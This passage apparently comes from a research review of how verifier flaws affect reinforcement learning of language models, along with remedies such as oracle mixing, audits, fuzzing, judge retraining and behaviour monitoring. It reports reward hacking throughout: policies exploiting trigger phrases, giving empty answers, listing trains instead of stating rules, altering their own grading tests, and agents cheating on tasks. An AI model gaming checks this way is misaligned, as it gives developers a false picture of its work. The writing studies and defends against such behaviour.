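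| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Uses the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Answers correctly without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, whether they were common or rare. As training makes correct answers more common, it also spreads a phrase that goes with them. Soon every response contains the phrase and passes, so learning stops early.

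Among trigger phrases with a negative conditional advantage, those that were initially common came to dominate the policy's outputs and accuracy collapsed, while rare ones disappeared. A likely reason is that correct answers earn the same reward as the trigger. If the trigger is rare enough, the policy learns to answer correctly before the trigger can spread, and the trigger then offers no extra reward.

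Each phrase had only one training run, and the frequencies covered a narrow range. Much rarer triggers may never come up. A run of 500 updates samples 128,000 responses, so a phrase that appears once in a million responses would probably not appear.

The harm a verifier flaw does depends on the policy being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw triggered by that word did it no harm. But accepting near misses harmed it more than it harmed the other models. Its accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%, where it plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them gave it little reason to improve. A tolerance of 0.01% is realistic, since Xin found the same tolerance in a checker configuration for mathematics.

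The trigger must also work reliably to make training collapse. When "python" made the checker accept a wrong answer only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. A correct answer gets no more reward than a trigger that always works, but on average it gets twice as much as one that works half the time.

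### Why the error rate is a poor guide

A narrower tolerance can do more harm than a wider one. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted and placed it entirely above or entirely below the correct answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policies trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B.

Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the policy's estimates are spread evenly between 95 and 105. A checker that accepts anything from 90 to 110 passes all of them, so training does not push the estimates in either direction. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, about half of them pass, and training rewards the policy for overestimating. The policy can make all its answers pass by shifting its estimates up by 5.

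An extremely high false-negative rate, on the other hand, only delayed learning. In one experiment, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both could then improve at arithmetic, because only correct answers could earn a reward. But if a checker rejects every possible answer to a type of problem, the policy learns nothing from those problems.

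Errors can also interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the rule against English with the "Certainly" trigger and gave the rule priority, Qwen3-1.7B's learning was only delayed. Answering in Chinese kept it from using the trigger. OLMo3-7B collapsed completely, although neither flaw alone had caused a collapse.

#### Using the oracle some of the time

A developer with an accurate but resource-intensive verifier could use it for some updates and a less demanding one for the rest. In the runs that had reached a plateau, using the oracle for one update in ten was mostly enough to delay learning instead of stalling it. The flawed checker accepted nearly everything by then, so its updates barely changed the policy, and most of the learning came from the oracle's updates.

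With the "python" trigger, using the oracle for one update in ten only slowed the collapse. The other nine updates kept reinforcing a way of answering that was usually wrong. Preventing the collapse required the oracle for every second update, which reduces oracle use by at most half. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These experiments used simple arithmetic and artificial flaws. The main results held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But a real verifier may have many flaws at once, and its developer won't know which words to look for.

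### Flaws that nobody planted

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a natural example in a benchmark of logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, with labels showing which travel east. The model must find the rule behind the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". There are many ways to write the same rule, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the correct labels. A response that only lists the eastbound trains also produces the right labels, so it passes without stating any rule.

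The researchers built a stricter checker that renames the trains and cars before applying the rule, so a real rule still works but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 updates, one with each checker. In the run with the original checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about update 250. The original checker's reward then kept climbing while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

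Released models also took this shortcut, mostly on hard puzzles. Helff and colleagues counted 458 shortcuts in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half. OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano listed trains on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the full GPT-5 did so on one. OLMo-3 32B never did it in 1,000 puzzles, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, did it 13 times. Only models that the researchers believed had been trained with verifiable rewards took the shortcut. However, the researchers presumed which of OpenAI's models had such training, and two OLMo models that did have it never took the shortcut.

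#### Learned verifiers and tests that the policy can change

Learned verifiers can make training collapse completely, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier did. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Agrawal, Liu and Huang in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on rewards from a process reward model, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. In another study that Gupta and Joshi survey, 94% of a policy's responses became a stock opening phrase that a language model judge accepted as a solution.

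Whether a policy finds such a flaw depends partly on chance. When one team trained a policy on MATH with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, 5 of 10 runs collapsed. In most of those runs, the policy settled on empty responses within about 170 updates. The runs differed only in random seed, so a developer who tried this judge once might have concluded it was safe.

A policy can also cheat by changing the tests that grade it. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated in this way. During reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 updates, and their true reward collapsed. Of eight models that had not seen the examples, two learned to cheat, and their true reward reached a plateau. This fits the finding that the initial frequency of a behavior matters, and suggests that a few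 bad examples can start the cheating.

### Flawed rewards for explanations

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, created a task in which a program can judge both a model's answers and its reasons exactly. The model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action, and must cite the features that led to the decision, such as the user's role or the tool involved. The ten features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for a program to work out which sets of features are sufficient to determine each decision.

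The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (how fully the explanation covers a sufficient reason). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 updates with this reward and with several degraded versions of it. Before training, the model's exact score on unseen rules was 0.731. The table shows the score after training, with two values where they ran the experiment twice.

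| Reward used in training | Exact score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Verifier with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | 0.865 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |

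The sufficiency and recall rewards were optimistic, meaning they scored explanations above their true quality on average. Neither penalized irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. One explanation from late in training listed eight features when only three mattered. With full recall and a precision of 3/8, its exact score would be about 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier would not penalize it. At the end of the first sufficiency run, the verifier's average score on unseen rules was 0.940, while the exact score was 0.667.

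The reward for correct decisions failed for a different reason. The model already made nearly every decision correctly, so all the responses in a group usually earned a reward of 1, and 137 of the 150 updates provided no learning signal. The verifier scored the decisions accurately but did not score the explanations, which the training was meant to improve.

Random errors were more harmful here than in most of the accept-or-reject experiments. With ten features, an error rate of 15% per feature affects about 80% of responses. Both runs at the 15% rate left the model worse than before training. With an earlier version of the training software, which did not limit the size of updates, the score at the same error rate fell to 0.083.

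#### Auditing a verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for a measurement that would predict the damage. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations of different quality and recorded how often it preferred the worse one, counting ties as half. This selection error was 50% for the verifier that checked only decisions and 21% for the sufficiency verifier. The loss in exact score, compared with training on the exact reward, roughly followed

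loss ≈ β × selection error × share of updates that carried a signal

with β equal to 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which score explanations too low. For the same amount of misranking, then, optimistic verifiers did more than twice as much harm. Verifiers that gave the wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little or none, because GRPO-style training depends on comparisons within a group.

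In a second implementation, the sufficiency reward again lowered the score in all ten runs, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. One model's score barely fell at first but fell by 0.087 after better initial training, so a policy may need some skill before it can exploit a verifier. Because the size of the loss varied so much, the audit is more useful for choosing between verifiers than for predicting how large a loss will be. It also requires trusted scores for the test explanations, which are harder to get outside an artificial task.

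### When does the share of hacked responses grow?

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) addresses this question mathematically. It treats training as a smooth increase in the average reward and assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response. Wrong responses that the verifier accepts are called hacks. If the verifier accepts a share *p* of all responses, and a share *q* of those accepted are hacks, then the policy's true accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*).

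Training raises *p*, but *q* can rise or fall. If *p* goes from 40% to 60% while *q* goes from 30% to 40%, accuracy rises from 28% to 36%. If *p* then reaches 80% and *q* reaches 70%, accuracy falls to 24%, even though the reward has risen throughout.

The condition for *q* to grow depends on how the three kinds of response share the policy's parameters. Let *s*_G, *s*_H and *s*_N be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The hacked share grows when

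(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* ‖*s*_H − *s*_G‖² > 0

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses, and negative if they favor correct responses over hacks. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It increases with *q* because hacks account for more of the reward when they make up more of the accepted responses.

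The simplest case is a policy that chooses among three responses, one of each kind, with a separate parameter for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2*q*, so the share of hacks among accepted responses grows only if it is already more than half. In a language model, the same parameters affect many responses, which can raise or lower this threshold. In one of the researchers' simulations, the hacked share grew from 30%, and accuracy improved for a while before it declined.

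#### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that the verifier's verdicts alone cannot reveal hacks. If the verifier gives the same verdicts when every accepted response is correct as it does when some are hacks, the training records are identical, and no monitoring program that relies only on those records can distinguish the two cases. A developer who reads the responses and notices that they are empty is using outside knowledge of what counts as correct.

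The researchers call such outside checks audits. Their method modifies the update to make hacks found in audits less likely, after removing any part of the change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture that included equal numbers of correct responses and hacks.

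After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The audits were error-free and the hacks all followed a similar pattern, so auditing a quarter was probably enough to catch it. More varied hacks or less reliable audits would make the correction harder.

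### Cheating by deployed models

Deployed models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

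Flawed verifiers may have taught some models to cheat, but these rates can't establish this because the models also differ in their training data, their tasks and any training meant to discourage cheating. The test also counts behavior that doesn't have to involve fooling a verifier. For example, Faisal describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a file that another team was still using.

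## How much does a better verifier improve training?

Replacing a sound rule-based checker with a more accurate one has usually raised benchmark scores by only one to three percentage points, but replacing a verifier that the policy can fool may rescue a training run. Both claims are provisional because few experiments change only the verifier, and researchers have repeated hardly any of them.

### Changing only the verifier

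Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests in their MBPP experiments with a language model judge. The judge read a program and a test and predicted whether the program would pass, without running it. The judge was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in one run and 30 billion in another. The researchers then scored both trained policies with real tests.

| Verifier used to train Qwen3 8B | Best validation reward | Final validation reward |
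|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

At its peak, the policy trained with the larger judge achieved 93% of the improvement that came from training with real tests, and the policy trained with the smaller judge achieved 53%. The smaller judge's policy peaked after about 40 steps. Its real score then fell while the judge's scores rose, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization.

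Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs that the small judge accepted were wrong. These false positives may have caused the damage, but their larger share may also be partly a result of it, because a policy that writes more wrong programs gives its judge more chances to accept one. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge once and measured it only on its own policy's programs, so they do not claim to have isolated the cause.

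Gupta and Joshi describe a similar comparison from the second VerifyBench. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If half the responses used to measure accuracy were correct, an 81% accurate judge has a J of 0.62. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, random errors at a J of 0.6 did almost no harm, so these judges' errors probably followed patterns that the policy could learn.

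### Rechecking rejected answers

Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so one remedy is to have a small model review only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier built for this purpose, raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer. Its developers did not report how many wrong answers it accepted.

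Huang and colleagues tried the same arrangement with a general model with no training as a verifier. The policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 with rules alone to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. Their fine-tuned verifier was more accurate offline, but the policy trained with it reached only 55.6 before the collapse described earlier. On another set of training problems, using the fine-tuned verifier lowered the average from 58.7 to 55.5.

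xVerify is far more accurate than the rule-based math-verify at classifying answers. As a reward, it was worth only 0.8 points more, Gupta and Joshi report. It does seem to be hard to fool. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with a 3-billion-parameter version, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout.

### Why offline accuracy is a poor guide

A good checker leaves little room for improvement. Suppose a policy solves a problem 20% of the time and the checker's only fault is rejecting 10% of correct answers at random. The average advantage gap is then 2.34, compared with 2.5 for an oracle, so a perfect checker would strengthen the signal by about 7%. TinyV had more room to improve training because its developers trained on hard problems, where the rule-based checker rejected many more correct answers.

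The policy can also make a checker more accurate by adapting to it. In the xVerify experiments, policies trained with math-verify learned to box their answers, a format the checker could read. An offline test counts every unboxed correct answer as a checker error, but these errors become rare once the policy has learned the format.

Other errors become more common during training. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) tested a trained verifier on an artificial sequence-search problem. The verifier was much less reliable on responses from the policy trained against it than its accuracy on the base policy's responses suggested. A flaw that affects one test response in a thousand lowers measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, however often the policy later exploits it.

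Accuracy also doesn't fully measure how well a verifier ranks the responses in a group, and GRPO uses that ranking. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard benchmark but trained better policies.

### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and the developer knows their rates, arithmetic can undo their average effect. A wrong response earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate, and a correct one earns J more than that. The following correction therefore restores averages of 0 and 1:

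corrected reward = (verifier's reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. An accepted response gets a reward of 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about +1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about −0.14. The verifier accepts a correct response 80% of the time, so the average reward for a correct response is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. The average for a wrong response is 0.

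The correction makes individual rewards noisier. The corrected rewards for accepted and rejected responses differ by 1 ÷ J, so when J is 0.1, a single mistaken verdict changes the reward by 10. The correction must come after GRPO normalizes the rewards, because normalization would otherwise cancel it.

Cai, Wang and colleagues, who measured the error rates of rules and language models on MATH-500, proposed a correction of this kind and another that uses only the false-negative rate. One rate can be enough because the update only has to be in the right direction. In the example above, suppose accepted responses get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong responses less likely. A different false-positive rate would change only the −0.7.

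Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting for this rate raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues used a related method with real reward models and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics, but they needed labeled responses to estimate the error rates.

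Both methods assume that every correct response has the same chance of rejection. Wrong answer keys violate this assumption because their errors all fall on the mislabeled problems. A correction based on the average rate adjusts every problem equally, so it still penalizes correct answers to the mislabeled ones. When Zhu and Kang trained on answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes, the correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

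Error rates can also change as the policy learns to pass a partial check, so an estimate made before training can become outdated. Nobody has yet tested either correction against errors that the policy can exploit.

### Repairing the verifier before training

Developers can fix many verifier faults before training. Zhang's audit of the base model's programs shows which test suites need repair. Repairing the 18 worst would remove about half of the rewards for wrong programs, according to Gupta and Joshi. The effect on ability may be small, since much stronger tests barely improved Zhang's policy. At that scale, the main benefit of the repair is a training reward that more accurately reflects whether a program is correct.

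Gupta and Joshi report that an automated process fixed 9 of 11 exploitable software repair tasks for $3.60 in total. In another study, stricter graders for tool-using agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' success at the tasks.

Discarding defective tasks can improve training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used an AI agent to check whether each software task had clear instructions and tests that matched them. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be defective than those it often solved. A success rate of zero may therefore be due more to a defective task than to a weak policy. Training on the tasks that remained after filtering improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

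Fuzzing is a way to find bugs by feeding software large numbers of altered inputs. Ray applied it to verifiers, using software that takes tasks with known answers and generates faulty responses, such as one that states two different final answers. The software then runs each response through both the ordinary verifier and a stricter version. Any wrong response that only the ordinary verifier accepts points to a specific bug.

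In Ray's tool-call example, a model must produce a structured command. A verifier that checked only for the required fields accepted 87% of wrong commands. Adding a check of the tool's name reduced this to 75%, and adding a check of the values in the fields reduced it to 37%. Also rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text reduced it to zero on the same test cases.

The process doesn't need a GPU, but it finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to generate. Ray also tested the effect of the bugs by running simple programs that searched among response templates, rather than by training a language model. With the faulty mathematics verifier, one such search reached an average reward of 0.97 while only 15% of its responses were correct.

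**Retraining a judge on its failures.** Gupta and Joshi tested this remedy against a policy that was actively exploiting a judge. In the experiment where half of the runs on MATH collapsed, they searched for short strings that made the judge accept wrong answers and fine-tuned it to reject them. They report that the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and that none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets happened again. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

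### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers, such as small sets of unit tests, are trustworthy when they reject a response but not when they accept one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, propose a method for such cases that makes rejected responses less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. The penalty on a rejected response is

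(2 ÷ β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under a reference model, and β controls how quickly the penalty fades. With β equal to 1, the downward push on the log-probability is 1 when the two models agree, 0.67 when the policy has halved the probability, and 0.02 when it has cut it to a hundredth. This keeps the policy from moving ever further away from mistakes it has already abandoned.

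The method then multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If 2 of 16 responses pass, the update has one-eighth of its full strength. If none pass, there is no update, because there is no accepted response to shift probability toward.

One study trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests using only the public tests. Those tests caught 91% of the base model's wrong programs, but 21% of the programs that passed were wrong.

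| Training method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Rejections only | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

Learning from rejections alone greatly widened coverage but barely improved single-attempt accuracy. GRPO gained 12 points in single-attempt accuracy from the same flawed tests, so the acceptances contained useful information that learning from rejections alone discards. A developer might still prefer the rejection-only method for a policy that will later make many attempts checked by a better verifier.

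The method also needs a verifier that catches many errors. When two Qwen models checked their own answers to olympiad mathematics problems, they caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. The method's pass@16 on these problems was 0.9 points higher than GRPO's for one model and 0.5 points lower for the other. An ordinary answer checker would also be a poor match, because its rejections are the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

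### Must the verifier keep improving?

The Qwen Team argues that developers must keep updating the verifier during training because no fixed reward remains effective as the policy improves. A verifier checks a substitute for what the user wants, and a stronger policy finds more ways to satisfy the substitute without doing what the user wants.

Its main experiment concerns software repair. Models could pass the tests by cheating, such as by finding the published fix online. In one sample, attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, versus 60% for all attempts. The team added a monitor that examined each attempt's commands, file edits and network use, and penalized suspicious behavior. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read new attempts and added any new tricks it found to the monitor's list.

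| Average over three SWE-bench versions | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no suspicious behavior | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, suspicious behavior | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. The experiment is good evidence for monitoring, but it does not test whether the monitor needed updating, because the team compared an updated monitor only with no monitor. A monitor frozen at the start might have worked just as well. The team also used the same monitor to determine which passes were clean, so any trick it missed would have raised the clean score.

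In another of the team's experiments, a judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, and the policy learned to write longer and longer code. Training with a judge that operated each page in a browser avoided this and produced better pages, without any need to update the judge in response to new tricks.

The claim is also too broad, because an exact checker for arithmetic stays exact however capable the policy becomes. It is more plausible for learned verifiers, which catch fewer of the mistakes made by stronger models. To test it directly, researchers could train one policy with a frozen verifier and another with an updated one, then have independent reviewers score both policies.

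### Which errors has each remedy faced?

Researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

| Remedy | Errors in the tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second look at rejected answers | Correct answers that rules reject | 6% to 26% more training time |
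| Gradient correction | Random errors, rejected formats, real reward models | Extra verdicts or labels to estimate error rates |
| Test-suite repair | Wrong programs that weak tests accept | 16 sampled programs per task for the audit, plus the repairs |
| Fuzzing | Known types of bug in checkers | Little computation, but someone must devise the faults |
| Judge retraining | Strings that fool the judge | A new search for each judge |
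| Learning only from rejections | Wrong responses that partial checks accept | Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy |
| Behavior monitoring | Improper ways to pass software tests | Review of new attempts throughout training |
| Oracle for some updates | Planted, exploitable errors | An oracle for 10% to 50% of updates |

### What a training report should measure

The most useful figures are the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses, at both the start and the end of training. Gupta and Joshi include these rates in a proposed reporting standard, with an allowance for sampling error. Estimating a false-positive rate of 5% to within 3 percentage points takes about 200 wrong responses, so a policy that is right 90% of the time must produce about 2,000 responses in total.

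A report should also show the oracle reward next to the training reward, since Moya and colleagues proved that wrongly accepted responses cannot be detected from the training record alone. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, suggests that when no oracle exists, every checkpoint should be scored with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. A real improvement should raise the panel's scores too. But the panel may miss the same errors as the training verifier, so people still need to read some of the accepted responses.

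Readers also need the verifier's version and settings, results from several runs, and both the best and final scores. With Plesner and colleagues' small judge, for example, the score peaked at 0.704 but ended at 0.652. Reports should include results from a second model family, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Since some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, a report should also include one run with random rewards and another that rewards only the answer format, and attribute to the verifier only the improvement beyond those two runs.

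## Which tasks can be given a usable verifier?

Nearly all the training runs described so far used mathematics, programming or puzzles, where an answer key, a set of tests or a short program can check a response. Most questions people ask language models have no such check. Developers have extended reinforcement learning to some of these questions by having a language model compare each response with a reference answer or a list of criteria. Coding agents can also write a checker for each task. Policies trained with language model judges improve, but they may also learn to meet the criteria with answers that are worse overall.

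### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A Sudoku puzzle is much harder to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. For example, finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli benefits most people would take years.

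Preparation can make checking easier. Checking a competition answer may mean solving the problem again if there is no answer key, but takes an instant if there is one. Test suites similarly make code easier to check.

Wei gives five conditions that make a task easy to train on. The table applies them to a competition problem, a software feature, a medical answer and a research hypothesis (the diet example).

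| Condition | Competition problem | Software feature | Medical answer | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: people agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly, if the request is clear | On facts, less on emphasis | Yes, given an agreed measure of health |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Yes for a judge model, no for a doctor | Years |
| Scale: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, in separate sandboxes | Yes for a judge model | Each diet needs its own participants |
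| Low noise: the verdict closely tracks quality | Mostly, though checkers reject some correct answers | Weak tests accept some wrong programs | Judges make mistakes, and criteria can be incomplete | Many other things affect health |
| Graded reward: the check can rank solutions | No, only right or wrong | Share of tests passed | Share of criteria met | Size of the effect |

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that nearly all popular benchmarks are objective, fast, scalable and low in noise. But he notes that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison.

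The experiments on verifier errors also suggest revising the low-noise condition, because a verifier's noise level matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause its mistakes.

### When checking is harder than solving

Checking an answer can be harder than producing it. For example, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers, but very hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. The belief that checking is easier than solving comes largely from problems like Sudoku, which are designed so that solutions are easy to check.

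Checking is especially hard when a claim must hold for every input, because no number of passed tests proves that a program always works. Lecture notes from Harvard (2021) give an example in binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. The program finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum, but its numbers wrap around to zero at 2³². If the ends are at 2³¹ and 2³¹ + 2, the sum wraps around to 2, and the program checks position 1 instead of the middle. Ordinary tests would never find this bug, because it appears only in lists with more than two billion entries. An automated solver found it by searching for values that violated the program's assumptions. According to the notes, however, no general-purpose tool can always determine whether a program meets its specification.

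A verifier for training can require evidence, such as a number's prime factors or a formal proof, and reject any response whose evidence it cannot confirm. It therefore does not have to judge every possible program. It will reject some correct responses, but these false negatives usually slow learning without misdirecting it.

A formal check works only if someone can state the requirement precisely. Nobody has formally defined what it means for medical advice to leave out nothing important. A second model can search for omissions, and a person can often confirm one that the model points out, but a search that finds none does not prove that nothing is missing.

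### Tasks must also be cheap to repeat

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. His main example is computer use, where he finds that progress has been much slower than in programming, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop. A software project can be copied for each of a thousand agents, but an online shop will block that many agents from practicing on its checkout page.

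Patel acknowledges other possible causes, such as a shortage of good image and video data in pretraining. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies of popular websites and applications.

Running a business or winning a court case or election is harder to copy. Reflection's Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during its training run. If each attempt at building a business took two years, one GRPO group of eight would require eight businesses and two years to produce eight rewards. The businesses would also face different customers and competitors, so the rewards would not show whether the most successful one had made better decisions or had better luck.

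Wei's conditions cover the resources needed to check a solution, whereas Patel is concerned with those needed to produce one. Patel attributes the difficulty to the number of examples models need in training, so a method that learned from fewer attempts would make his condition easier to meet.

### Reference answers in other subjects

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers in science, so the smallest step beyond mathematics is to keep the reference answer and have a language model compare responses with it.

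*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two projects that took this step. General-Reasoner trained on 200,000 questions from fields including physics, finance and policy, and gained ten points on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. This gain reflects the broader training questions as well as the verifier, so it does not show how much the verifier contributed. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* used one reward model to grade answers in medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics, without adjusting it for each subject.

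This method works only for questions with a definite answer that someone already knows. It doesn't suit a doctor's reply to a worried parent, because two good replies may have little text in common.

### Scoring a response with a rubric

A rubric breaks the quality of an open-ended response into criteria that a judge model can check one by one. In the method that Gunjal and colleagues propose, a language model reads a question and its reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then writes 16 responses, and a judge decides which criteria each response meets. The reward is

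(total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

and GRPO compares the rewards within the group as usual.

One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) during the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction can cause harm. The table shows how two invented responses score under the question's rubric. Response A applies the formula and recommends 780 mEq, while Response B recommends 150 mEq and briefly explains why.

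| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains what the base deficit means | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
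| Reward | | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The safer response gets the higher reward, so the update favors it. But response A still gets 0.38 even though it recommends about five times the appropriate dose. Adding the formula, the patient's values and a sentence about the base deficit to response B would raise its reward to 0.87 without improving its advice.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of using the weighted sum. Compared with training on overall scores from a judge without a rubric, this raised results in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

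GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so the policy's score may have risen partly because it learned to produce what that judge scores highly. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice.

Another of their experiments separates the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. The researchers trained on some HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

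| What the judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
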